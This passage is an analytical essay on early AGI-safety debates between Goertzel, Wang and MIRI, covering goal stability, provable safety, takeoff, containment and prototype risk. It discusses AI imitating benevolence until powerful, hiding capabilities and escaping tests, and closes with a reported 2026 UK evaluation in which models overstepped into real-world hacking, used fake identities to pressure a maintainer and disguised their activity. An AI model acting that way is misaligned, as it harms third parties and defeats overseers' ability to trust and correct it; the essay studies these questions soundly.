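5. A Tester checks any new Predictor against the system's recorded history, to see how well it would have predicted the past.

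Roughly, the Metaprogram looks for the program P that gives the highest total of Pr(W | P) × U(W) over all possible futures W, where Pr(W | P) is the Predictor's estimate and U(W) is the Goal Evaluator's score. If nothing can alter how the system calculates U, it gets better at pursuing the same goal as it grows more intelligent. Goertzel called this property "steadfastness". The formula also suggests why he thought the design was too wasteful to run. The system has to search a vast number of possible programs and futures, and repeat the search for each component it tries to improve.

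People can find some limits of GOLEM's steadfastness without building it. A GOLEM with a harmful goal would keep that goal too. The Tester judges a Predictor only against records of the past, but a machine that is rapidly becoming more intelligent will keep meeting situations unlike any in those records. Goertzel (2014) offered an "informal but careful argument", not a proof, that the design might keep its goals. When he announced an earlier paper on goal preservation, Goertzel (2008) likewise warned readers not to conclude from its equations that he had proved anything.

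Goertzel later distinguished a fixed GOLEM, in which the Metaprogram, the Tester and the Goal Evaluator never change, from an adaptive one in which everything can change. The fixed version looked easier to prove safe. But in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) argued that a system would often find ways to adapt its other parts around the fixed ones, and might also ask, bribe or negotiate with people to change the fixed parts.

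Instead he proposed giving the system a "metagoal" of managing its own goals sensibly. Part of the mathematics comes from the contraction mapping theorem. In a simplified version, let F map the system's goals before a round of self-modification to its goals afterwards, and let d measure the distance between two sets of goals. If some number c below 1 satisfies d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) for every x and y, then repeated rounds will bring the system's goals closer and closer to a single stable set. With c = 0.9, after twenty rounds its goals are at most about 12% as far from that set as they were at the start.

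The theorem is certain, but it doesn't show that the stable goals are good, and researchers still have to find out whether a real system meets its condition. Goertzel didn't think the problem was fully solvable in any general and realistic way. He wanted people to start experimenting with metagoals in the early systems they already had.

### The Institute's position in 2013

By October 2013 the Institute had become MIRI, and Muehlhauser was trying to correct the impression that it expected certainty. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) concedes much of what Goertzel had said, though it does not mention him.

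Muehlhauser began with an encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979. Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break it could also efficiently factor large numbers, and people called it "provably secure". But nobody had proved that factoring was hard. Rabin's definition of security also didn't cover an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing, and Ron Rivest soon pointed out that such an attacker would find the system much easier to break. Security proofs can also be wrong. In 2007, Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof. Two years later another group easily broke the scheme, because the proof contained an unnoticed error.

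Muehlhauser concluded that no AGI could be provably friendly in the strongest sense, since people might make a mistake in the definition or the reasoning. He thought friendliness would be harder to specify than security because it involves a lot of philosophy, which humans are notoriously bad at. He didn't expect anyone to verify a whole AGI, but suggested that early AGIs might have a top control layer designed so that people could prove things about it. He summed up MIRI's view as being that a Friendly AI would definitely fail without a proof of correctness, and would have only a chance of working with one.

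The examples from cryptography support only the first half of that claim, because they show proofs failing but don't show that everything without a proof fails. For the second half, Muehlhauser quoted a 2005 comment by Yudkowsky. He said that if the underlying logic is consistent, a ten-thousand-step proof is as reliable as a ten-step one, because the steps have no independent chances of failure. But if a machine relies on testing and makes a million changes to its code, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining its goals, the goals have only about a 37% chance of surviving. This is a good reason to want proofs for a machine that rewrites itself many times, but it doesn't show that an unproved system would definitely fail. The proofs also wouldn't help if the original goal were wrong.

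The cryptographic failures are also mixed evidence about whether people learn of flaws by reasoning or by building. Rivest found the gap in Rabin's definition by thinking about what an attacker might do. Daniel Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on an early version of the RSA encryption system exploited the error messages returned after failed attempts, the sort of detail that is easy to miss until someone has built the system.

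The argument has since resumed. *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls for mathematical proof to protect people from AGI. But part of its plan is to extract formal descriptions of what existing neural networks have learned, so those networks would have to be built first. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple, at the UK research agency ARIA, proposed combining proofs with scientific models of the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that such models give estimates about the physical world, not guarantees. This is close to what Goertzel said in 2010, though it doesn't depend on a revolution in physics.

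### Two precedents for starting early

An undated post by MIRI gave two examples of people working on a security problem long before it arrived: covert channels and post-quantum cryptography.

A covert channel sends information through a part of a computer that nobody meant to carry messages. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes the risk that a customer gives confidential data to a service on a shared computer and the service leaks it to the service's owner. Even if the service can't send messages, it can make the computer run faster or slower, for example by changing how often it moves data in and out of memory. Another program can read these changes as a code, usually without the customer noticing.

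MIRI wrote in its post that researchers had studied covert channels successfully for decades before anyone saw one used in a real attack. That timing is hard to establish. Jonathan Millen, who had worked on covert channels at the research organisation MITRE, told Muehlhauser that we might never know when the first real attacks happened. Copying data leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed, and victims don't like to admit to one. Millen's only evidence of attacks before 1999 was a remark at a workshop by Robert Morris, a former chief scientist of the US National Computer Security Center, who said there had been some but would not elaborate.

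The systems at risk did exist. Schell, a retired Air Force colonel who helped create the US government's standards for secure computers, told Muehlhauser (2014) in *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* that people had recognised the problem years before Lampson named it, while developing military computers that held secrets but also served users without clearance. In the late 1960s, engineers had tried and failed to secure computers by breaking into them and patching the holes. An official report set out the problem in 1970, and two years later an expert panel planned a research programme that would take a decade or two. Millen thought this was the usual pattern, in which someone notices an existing weakness but can't tell how soon anyone will exploit it.

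Covert channels show that people can study an attack before they see one, when they already have the machines it would work on, but in 2012 nobody had an AGI with weaknesses to notice. Schell said that even in the few cases of early work he knew of, people had rarely managed to apply much of it when the challenge came. He blamed impatient businesses and vested interests more than any lack of knowledge. Like the builders, he thought that when engineers believe they know how to make a secure system, only research that includes an implementation can show whether they are right.

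Post-quantum cryptography is a better precedent for the Institute, although MIRI's post mentioned it only in passing. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a large quantum computer to factor big numbers efficiently. Such a computer would break Rabin's system, for example, though his proof would still be valid. Nobody knew how to build one, but cryptographers could start looking for replacements. If Wang's strong claim held for technology in general, Shor could not have known what a quantum computer would break before one was built.

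But Shor had a precise mathematical description of a quantum computer, based on a well-tested physical theory. Cryptographers could also build the replacement systems and attack them on ordinary computers. AGI researchers had no agreed description of the machine they were worried about. The most precise description available was AIXI, which Wang did not regard as intelligent. The precedent therefore helps the Institute only as far as the Institute's theory describes the AGI that someone eventually builds.

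### Small models of parts of the problem

The reader of Muehlhauser and Wang who wanted tests on toy models offered the Institute a way to use part of Wang's argument without accepting the rest. People had to be able to control the models, which would show how particular parts of the code behaved. A model of how a program changes its own goals, for instance, would not need broad abilities, so it would not be a prototype in Goertzel's sense, and the Institute would have less reason to worry about it.

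MIRI came to use toy models too, though mostly mathematical ones. In the post with the two precedents, MIRI described its method as deciding what behaviour people would want from an AGI, trying to build a simple model that has it, and studying what goes wrong. When it tried this with self-modifying agents, it ran into an obstacle from Löb's theorem. Such a model can show that an idea fails even under ideal conditions, but not how a working program would behave when short of time or memory.

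Other readers discussed how to run a toy model safely. One suggested using theory to set a time limit. If analysis showed that a program would need at least 35 minutes on a given computer to become more capable than its author, it should be safe to run it for half an hour. Another replied that programs might differ as much as people do, and that learning often comes in jumps, so an unusual program might need far less time than the average. They agreed that someone would have to work out what self-improvement is and how to measure it before the experiments could start.

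Goertzel proposed an experiment of this kind in *Goals That Grow Back* in July 2026. He complained that the old arguments about whether a self-improving machine would keep its values concerned "agents no one has built" and properties no one could measure. He proposed copying an OmegaCLAW agent into a sandbox, deleting the statement of one of its goals and some of the memories that supported it, and measuring whether and how quickly the goal came back. According to his mathematics, the total drift stays below a fixed limit if the agent repairs its goals between changes by more than the next change disturbs them. Otherwise, the goals can gradually be lost even though each step looks harmless. He had not yet measured this in a running agent.

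The reader who doubted the time limit also doubted that testing the parts would be enough. Even if each module worked as expected, the whole system might still go wrong, perhaps by using its combined skills to escape the test. Someone would have to put the modules together and run them to find that out by experiment.

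## Whether people who have built nothing can have grounds for their claims

A builder could accept that some safety problems can be studied on paper and still see no reason to listen to the Singularity Institute. The complaint that its theorists had built nothing is separate from the claim that people have to learn safety by building. If that claim is true, a theorist might still learn what matters by reading the builders' results. If it is false, this particular group of theorists might still be doing poor work. The complaint can mean three things, which the builders did not always keep apart:

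1. The word of people who have built nothing carries little weight.
2. They lack practical knowledge that a person gets only by building.
3. They have not given good arguments for their conclusions.

Only the complaint about arguments bears directly on whether AGI is as dangerous as the Institute thought. The other two complaints are about the speakers, and an inexperienced speaker can be right. A conclusion can also be true when no argument is given for it, but outsiders then have only the speaker's word to rely on, so the speaker's experience matters a good deal.

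### The word of a builder

Eyal Dechter's reply to the philosopher Huw Price relies almost entirely on experience. In the New York Times essay *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) explained why he was helping to found a Cambridge centre to study technologies that might wipe out humanity, including AI. Three days later, in *Is AI scary?*, Dechter (2013) wrote that he was "not remotely worried". He felt that his view was informed because he had spent many months working on an AI algorithm with an evolutionary aspect. He chose to respond to one of Price's points rather than explain why he held this view.

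Months spent struggling to make an algorithm work are some evidence, but it is hard to tell of what. They give someone a reason to think that AGI is a long way off, but not that it will be safe when it arrives.

Goertzel made a similar appeal in 2025 in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He contrasted his decades of work on AGI systems with Yudkowsky's record, which he said was mostly one of warning about them. Unlike Dechter, he also gave his reasons, so his experience mattered less to his argument.

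Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, used a sprinkler to explain why. Suppose that a sprinkler is on for a tenth of the night, and that the pavement is slippery 90% of the time when it is on. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. In the same way, an expert's opinion is evidence because experts tend to respond to good arguments. Someone who has the whole argument and can follow it has little left to learn from the opinion:

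P(true | argument, expert) = P(true | argument)

Yudkowsky admitted that this is never exactly right in practice. An expert is more likely to know about evidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a step in it may take intuitions that come only with thirty years of experience. Robin Hanson objected in the comments that people rarely publish a full technical case, and what they do publish is often a small part of what convinced them. So Goertzel's decades of experience should still give his claims some credibility. But Hanson's point also helps the Institute, whose members may have had better reasons than the ones they had written down.

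The builders did not all agree. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, as telling other AI developers that they should listen to Yudkowsky, even if it was annoying to admit that he was right. The blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists people in the field who had spoken about extreme risk or a near-term singularity, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The list leaves out anyone who was not concerned, so it shows that some experts were worried but not how many.

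### What building teaches

Wang argued, in his milder wording, that people without the right idea of AGI were very unlikely to know how to make it safe. Legg had made a more cautious version of the point in 2008, when he commented on one of Yudkowsky's posts that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss some important things.

Legg was probably right, but people who miss important things are at least as likely to underestimate a problem as to exaggerate it. A lack of practical knowledge is therefore a better reason to distrust the Institute's remedies than to dismiss its warnings. Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell and was not an AI researcher, drew roughly this conclusion. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he complained that the Institute had weak arguments, few impressive endorsements and no achievements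 that would test its staff's judgement. But he did not think this made AGI safe. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute ever launched an AGI it believed to be Friendly, even if a hundred brilliant and experienced people had checked the reasoning. One of his reasons was that nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.

Inexperience can also make people too worried. Someone who has never tried to write a self-improving program may imagine that this is easy, and so expect a hard takeoff too readily. Builders' experience should have been most useful in correcting this mistake, but they could have shared much of it by reporting how often their programs' changes to themselves helped and how often those changes broke something. Goertzel's 2026 account of OmegaCLAW damaging its own code is a small example of such a report, and readers can weigh it without having built anything.

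The builders had no AGI to learn from either. The OpenCog design that Muehlhauser and Goertzel discussed in 2012 was about half implemented, and in 2025 Goertzel's team was still creating its successor, Hyperon. That year he also wrote that larger language models would not become AGI and that his team was building Hyperon very differently. Over decades of work, he had learned about one family of attempts at AGI, but not much about how a finished AGI behaves.

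Wang's standard is hard for anyone to meet. He told Muehlhauser that only actual AI research would show which kind of AGI was possible, so nobody in 2012 could show that they had the right idea. Wang could cite NARS as evidence, but Goertzel could cite OpenCog, a very different design.

Yudkowsky had some experience of trying to build AGI, though he was a long way from having a working system. In 2000 he visited Webmind, Goertzel's AI company in New York, to persuade its staff to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. According to Goertzel, he also showed them Flare, a programming language he was developing to create AGI.

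### The missing argument

Goertzel's complaint about arguments was the most specific of the three. In the 2010 essay that IEET published, he wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear logical argument for the Scary Idea. He asked readers to send him a link if he was wrong. In the meantime he assembled the argument himself, from what people at the Institute had told him and what he could find online:

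1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon develop others that leave little room for people.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

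Goertzel agreed that the argument made sense if one accepted its premises. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but was much less convinced by the rest. For example, he thought human values were robust because they had changed a great deal and taken many forms. That is weak evidence about machines, since all those changes took place in human minds, which have a lot in common.

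Goertzel had a better answer to the claim about random minds. In 2010, Anna Salamon of the Institute gave a guest lecture to a class he and his father were teaching at Rutgers University. As Goertzel remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI would almost surely destroy humanity unless its makers had based it carefully on an explicit theory of Friendliness. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random would almost certainly not be Friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, and then raise it with care. She answered that the risk was still not zero, and that with so much at stake it was better to be safe than sorry.

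Goertzel was right that the odds for a random mind are a poor guide to a mind that people have designed. The Institute needed to show that a careful designer would still probably fail to give a mind the right values, which is why the claim that values are fragile matters so much. Goertzel was also right to object to the retreat from "almost sure" to "not zero", because a person might reasonably abandon a project over the first but only take precautions over the second.

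In March 2012 Goertzel asked the Institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied publicly the same day that the idea was a common view at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He planned to write one for whatever he still believed after working through the reasoning. The philosopher David Chalmers had recently published a careful paper on the singularity, and Muehlhauser wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written it ten years earlier. Goertzel thanked him for a "genuinely rational response".

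Muehlhauser's concession shows that Goertzel's complaint was fair in 2012, but not that the Institute had no argument. One reader of their dialogue found it strange that anyone thought the argument was missing, and summarized it in a few lines. A hard takeoff quickly makes an AI enormously powerful, and its goals become fixed along the way. If those goals leave out anything that matters to people, the results will be horrible, and an AI is unlikely to arrive at human values by itself. The argument is clear enough to dispute, but it assumes a hard takeoff, which Goertzel did not.

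A later forum post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, supports him on this point. It argues that the case for a fast takeoff had significant gaps in the early and mid-2000s, so nobody should have been very confident of one then. Later arguments for a slower takeoff persuaded a number of people.

Goertzel responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by complaining that the Institute's arguments were full of holes. He repeated his reply about random minds and his objection to moving from "might" to "almost certainly". One reader noticed that he had also overstated the book's claim. Yudkowsky and Soares had written about a superintelligence built with anything like current technologies, and had not said that a beneficial AGI was impossible. It would have been more useful for Goertzel to ask whether Hyperon was different enough for their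 argument not to apply than to return to random minds.

The complaint applies to the builders too. Goertzel's confidence in OpenCog was partly intuition, and he told Muehlhauser that he would probably follow his own intuition over somebody else's if it came down to that. So in 2012 neither side had a complete argument for its predictions.

### Ignorance as a reason to go ahead

Yudkowsky thought the builders were treating this lack of knowledge as permission to go ahead. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he described how he had once done the same. In late 2002 he looked again at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that it would have been disastrous. He had argued at the time that it was worth going ahead without knowing everything. He came to believe this had seemed sensible only because he knew so little, since people who don't know the rules can't tell what harm breaking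 them will do.

He said he then heard the same thing from others who wanted to build AGI. When he tried to explain how few possible designs would turn out well, they would ask how he could be sure theirs was not one of them. To him, this was like asking how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery.

This is a good answer to someone who says only that nobody has proved the project dangerous. It does not answer Goertzel, who doubted that good designs were so rare. The two sides disagreed about the odds for AGI, whereas the odds of a lottery are known. Yudkowsky's own story doesn't establish the odds for AGI either, because nobody built the AI he had proposed in 1997.

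Yudkowsky also thought the field made it hard to stop. Researchers and the public wanted to see projects with programmers, so anyone who admitted to not being ready to write code lost status at once. The first commenter on his post jokingly told him to show them the code. Goertzel commented that trying to understand AGI before building it was theoretical AI research, and that a fair share of AI academics already did it. Two years before his essay on the Scary Idea, Goertzel was treating work without code as a normal part of the field.

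### Who has to prove what

If neither side can show what will happen, the dispute depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Yudkowsky put it on the builder. He decided that only a rule against proceeding until he knew it was safe could have prevented his earlier mistake. The case for this rule is that a builder exposes everyone to the risk, mostly without their consent, and cannot undo the result. When a commenter asked whether anyone could be completely certain that a design was safe, Yudkowsky replied that he was asking for a precise definition of Friendliness and a proof that the design met it at the start, not for complete certainty.

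Price also thought the optimists had to justify their view. He saw no compelling reason to be confident that people would come through the arrival of superior machines in reasonable shape, and he thought this was cause enough for concern. He asked those who doubted that such machines would ever arrive whether they would bet their grandchildren on it. But he was asking for research into the risks, not a halt to development. He borrowed a comparison from Tallinn, who had said it makes sense to wear a seat belt even when an accident is unlikely. The comparison suits Price's request better than Yudkowsky's rule, because wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort and doesn't stop the car.

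Wang put the burden of justification on those who wanted to restrict research. He told Muehlhauser that banning research because of imaginary risks harms humanity no less than risky research does, and that greater safety could come only from more research on all the related topics. Muehlhauser asked whether, by the same reasoning, people should work hard to make the H5N1 bird flu virus even deadlier to humans. In the rest of their published exchange, Wang defended his view of AGI but did not address the virus question. Some research evidently needs a justification before it starts. Wang needed to explain why AGI was different, and he could do that only by discussing how dangerous it was.

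The better argument for putting the burden of proof on the theorists is that delay also causes deaths. Goertzel pointed out that many people die every day, and he expected advanced AGI to cure diseases and greatly extend life. When commenters compared building an unproven AGI to committing the Holocaust, he replied, half joking, that people who avoided building a beneficial one out of speculative worry were killing his grandmother. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post added that if a small chance of disaster were enough to stop a technology, it would have stopped the water-wheel. On this view, someone who asks others to stop has to show that disaster is likely enough to outweigh the benefits lost by stopping.

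About 7 billion people were alive in 2012, and about 55 million died that year. Suppose, very generously to Goertzel, that AGI would have ended death immediately. A year's delay would then have led to 55 million deaths, or about 0.8% of the population. Counting only people alive at the time, the delay would have been worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points.

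By that standard, the Institute did not need to show that AGI was almost sure to kill everyone. Goertzel said he would stop if someone gave him a rational argument that his work would "most probably" be destructive to humanity. That test is far too demanding, since it would let him continue with a 40% chance of killing everyone. But the Institute did need to show that waiting would lower the risk, because waiting does not necessarily reduce a risk, even a large one.

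Legg told Yudkowsky that the Institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. He expected someone else to build the first powerful AGI before the Institute solved Friendliness, in which case the Institute's caution would make no difference. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there was no point in building AGI sooner unless the plan led to a good outcome. Nesov's reply is a good reason not to launch an unsafe AGI just to beat a rival, but it doesn't show that the rival will also wait.

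It seems fairest to ask each side for evidence about its own proposal. Someone who wants to switch on a machine that could kill everyone should have good evidence that it won't, and someone who wants to stop the whole field should have good evidence that stopping would help. In 2010, though, Goertzel was proposing to build only artificial toddlers and robot helpers. How much evidence he needed for those depends on whether one of them could become far more intelligent while people were still studying it.

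## The reply that an unsafe prototype is itself the danger

The Singularity Institute thought that an early AGI might become far more intelligent while people were still studying it. Experiments normally teach people about safety because they survive the failures and correct them. The Institute's reply to the builders was that people might not survive the first serious failure of an AGI. Put together from its papers, the reply has four premises:

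1. A prototype may go through a hard takeoff while people are studying it.
2. People can't see in advance when this will happen.
3. They could not contain the system afterwards.
4. The loss would be permanent.

### Where the premises come from

Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the first AI with humanlike ability at AI research might become superintelligent faster than researchers and policymakers could develop adequate safety measures. That ability is narrower than general intelligence. A system might have it and still fail Goertzel's coffee test, which requires making coffee in a strange house, so people waiting for it to pass that test could miss the danger. But the artificial toddlers and video game characters that Goertzel wanted to build first would not have been doing AI research.

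The Institute argued less directly that nobody would see the takeoff coming. Yudkowsky (2006), in the draft of his 2008 chapter on global risk, wrote that the range from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. Someone watching an AI improve steadily might therefore see a stupid machine for years, and then see it pass every human in a short time. He added that early humans had given the rest of the animal world no hint of the tanks they would build, and he compared the start of a takeoff to the moment a nuclear reactor's reaction becomes self-sustaining. These are reasons to expect a surprise, but they don't rule out a measurement that could give a warning.

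Yudkowsky and colleagues also argued that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, because it could not pursue its goals if people destroyed it. Good behaviour in the laboratory would then be weak evidence of safety. Laboratory tests would also miss any other failure that appears only in stronger systems.

On containment, Yudkowsky mocked the idea that intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees". Humans beat lions and wolves by inventing weapons, and a much more intelligent machine might find means that people had not thought to guard against. The 2010 paper concerned superintelligent machines with access to data networks and robots, so its argument applies less to a machine cut off from both. This limit doesn't help Goertzel much, because he and Pitt had rejected isolating their system and wanted it in constant contact with people.

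The loss would be permanent because the machine might use up what people need to live. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought it might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for some purpose of its own, not out of hatred, and that people would die out as a result. They also compared humans to the first self-copying molecule, which was crude but mattered because it came first. They thought the first self-improving AIs might have a similarly large effect on what followed.

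If any one of the four premises is false, people could escape disaster. They might never face a takeoff, or they might stop just short of it, switch the machine off, or recover from the damage. Goertzel therefore had to refute only one premise, but the Institute didn't need to be sure of any of them. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance of a takeoff, and a 50% chance at each later stage that people miss the signs, fail to contain the machine, and never recover. The chance of all four is then about 6%, which is high for an experiment that could kill everyone.

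### Whether a designed mind is like a random one

The four premises are not enough, because a machine with good goals could go through a hard takeoff without harming anyone. The Institute also had to show that a prototype's goals would probably be bad. In Goertzel's reconstruction of the Scary Idea, the claims about random minds and fragile human values support that conclusion.

Goertzel had already made the point many times when he told Salamon that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, he recalled having nearly the same argument with Tom McCabe, who worked on the 2010 paper, and with Michael Anissimov of the Institute. Years earlier, he had argued about it with Yudkowsky, Vassar and Emerson.

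Yudkowsky's chapter is more careful than the argument Goertzel remembered. It also describes a vast space of possible minds, in which two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. But Yudkowsky used this to argue that people can't predict an AI by imagining themselves in its place. He accepted that there is no general method for predicting what an arbitrary program will do, but argued that engineers can still make predictions because they choose designs they understand. An engineer who promises that a bridge will hold 30 tons only has to know this about that bridge, and can allow a margin for error.

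On that account, the chance of a safe mind depends on how far its designers can narrow the possibilities. If they can narrow them to a group in which half the minds are safe, their chance is 50%, even if only one in a trillion of all possible minds is safe.

Goertzel was relying on a roughly human-like architecture, friendly-looking goals and a caring upbringing to narrow the possibilities. This is uncomfortably close to one of the paths to catastrophe that Yudkowsky described, in which researchers combine working algorithms until the result is intelligent, without deeply understanding how it works, and expect it to be friendly without a clear idea of what would make it so. Goertzel had more theory than that, but OpenCog was a combination of several methods, and he expected to learn about the ethics of such systems largely by running them. This resemblance is a more serious criticism of his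 plan than any argument about random minds.

Yudkowsky also wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't deadly in itself, as long as people know they don't know. Goertzel admitted that he didn't know and wanted to experiment for that reason.

Goertzel's second answer was that a superintelligent machine might not keep a stupid goal. The example in the dialogue was a machine that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought such a machine was unlikely to change its goal. Goertzel replied that following explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so implicit processes would partly drive any real system, and it might drift from some goals towards others. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. Such drift could also work against his own plan, because a system that can drift away from a stupid goal its makers gave it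 could also drift away from kindness.

The two men also disagreed about Steve Omohundro's "basic AI drives", which the 2010 paper relied on to predict that AIs would compete with people for resources. Goertzel thought the argument for these drives worked only if distinct AIs were competing with one another, and he doubted they would be. Muehlhauser thought that even without competitors, an advanced AI would want to improve itself because this would help it achieve its final goals, whatever they were.

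### Goertzel's answers on takeoff, misuse and delay

Goertzel mainly replied to the Institute that a hard takeoff was very unlikely until gradual progress had produced a system clearly as smart as a very smart human. He thought people could therefore study artificial toddlers and robot butlers first with little risk. He did not deny that later systems might be dangerous, and his plan included a collective decision before anyone built them. The two sides disagreed mostly about how many prototypes people could study before the danger began, and whether they would notice when it did.

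A system might become good at AI research before it was plainly intelligent in other ways, and it might also hide what it could do. Gradual progress would make hiding easier to detect, since a system has to be fairly capable to hide anything well, and people should catch earlier systems doing it badly. It would help less with early skill at AI research, unless people were testing for that skill. Goertzel said in 2010 that he expected gradual progress, but he gave no argument for it. The Institute gave reasons for expecting a fast takeoff, but it also said that the rate was hard to estimate.

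In the essay on IEET's site, Goertzel said he was "a lot more worried" about malicious people, who might misuse early-stage AGIs or hurry to build a superhuman one. A superhuman AGI built in a hurry poses the danger the Institute described, except that its builder is reckless rather than careful. The risk of misuse therefore adds to the Institute's case against building prototypes. But it calls for different precautions, because a proof that a design was Friendly would not stop a thief from changing its goals. Keeping the code secret might, but OpenCog was open source.

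Goertzel's last answer was that people would die during any delay. If we generously assume that AGI would end death at once, a one-year delay in 2012 would have let about 0.8% of the population die. He also thought that people might not survive the century without AGI's help, because unaided human minds might be unable to deal with dangers such as biotechnology and nanotechnology. If those dangers had, say, a 0.2% chance each year of ending the human race, and AGI would remove them, the combined expected loss from a year's delay would be about 1% of the population.

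Yudkowsky and colleagues agreed that an AI smarter than humans could help eradicate diseases and avert nuclear risks. They even thought the prospect of such benefits would make a treaty against AI hard to enforce. But only an AGI that works as intended would bring those benefits. The harm from delay is therefore a reason to want a good AGI soon, and it supports building prototypes only if they are a quick and fairly safe way to get one.

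### The comparison with bird flu

To test Wang's claim that only more research on all related topics could bring greater safety, Muehlhauser asked him in their published exchange about making the H5N1 bird flu virus deadlier. The virologist Ron Fouchier had recently altered the virus. Muehlhauser said in the same message that he was not trying to compare virus research and AGI research broadly, and only wanted to understand why Wang rejected his advice to slow down work on AGI capabilities.

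The example works well for that purpose. If research on a deadlier virus can make people less safe, then doing more research on everything related to a danger does not always reduce it.

The example doesn't show that building AGI is as reckless as making a deadlier virus. People already knew that H5N1 could kill them, whereas Wang and Muehlhauser were still arguing about whether a baby AGI could hurt anyone. A deadlier virus also has little use except for study or as a weapon, while both sides expected great benefits from a good AGI. A builder could add that a baby AGI is more like a mild strain, which virologists study partly to prepare for a deadly one. But the Institute worried that a baby AGI might learn to rewrite itself in the laboratory.

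### When a prototype is worth its risk

A simple calculation can show how much risk a builder should accept. All the numbers in it are illustrative, since nobody in the dispute had measured any of them. Let *n* be the number of prototypes, and *p* the chance that any one of them causes a permanent catastrophe. Let *q*_before be the chance that the final AGI causes one if people build it without the lessons from the prototypes, and *q*_after the chance if they have those lessons. Prototypes are worth building if

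(1 − *p*)^*n* × (1 − *q*_after) > 1 − *q*_before

The left side is the chance of surviving every prototype and then the final AGI. The right side is the chance of surviving the final AGI without having built any prototypes.

Suppose that ten prototypes would cut the risk from the final AGI from 50% to 20%. If each prototype has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the left side is 0.99^10 × 0.8, or about 0.72. That is well above 0.50, so people should build them. If each has a 5% chance, the left side falls to about 0.48, and they should not. The break-even point is

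*p* = 1 − (0.5 / 0.8)^(1/10)

which is about 4.6%. By this standard, the 6% in the earlier illustration would be too high.

The break-even point moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk per prototype |
|---|---|
| Ten prototypes cut the final risk from 50% to 20% | 4.6% |
| It takes twenty prototypes to do this | 2.3% |
| Ten prototypes cut the final risk only from 50% to 40% | 1.8% |
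| Ten prototypes cut the final risk from 90% to 80% | 6.7% |

The last row is awkward for the Institute. Someone who thinks the final AGI will almost certainly kill everyone should accept more risk from prototypes, even if people learn only a little from them, because cutting the chance of extinction from 90% to 80% doubles the chance of survival. This argument assumes that somebody will build the final AGI anyway, whereas the Institute wanted people to wait until they had a safe design.

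The formula also leaves out what people could learn from theory alone. If theory could cut the final risk from 50% to 30%, the right side would be 0.70 instead of 0.50. Prototypes that cut it to 20% would then be worth building only if each had less than about a 1.3% chance of causing a catastrophe. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much theory can achieve, which the two sides dispute.

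The formula also simplifies by treating the prototypes as independent. Ten versions of OpenCog would share much of their design, so they might all be dangerous or all be harmless. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten are dangerous and a 95% chance that none is. The total risk from the prototypes is then 5%, rather than the 40% the formula gives, and people have a 76% chance of surviving both the prototypes and the final AGI. Building the prototypes is clearly worthwhile in that case, even though each one still has a 5% chance of being dangerous.

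Prototypes also differ in risk. An artificial toddler is presumably much safer than a machine that does AI research, and a builder could stop after the toddlers. Deciding before each prototype whether its lessons are worth its risk makes more sense than approving ten at once. But the most useful lessons may come from the most dangerous machines. Each prototype also brings AGI closer for everyone, including people who ignore the lessons.

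### The British test of July 2026

In July 2026, a test of AI models affected people outside the laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI, was measuring how well several models could hack. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

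According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

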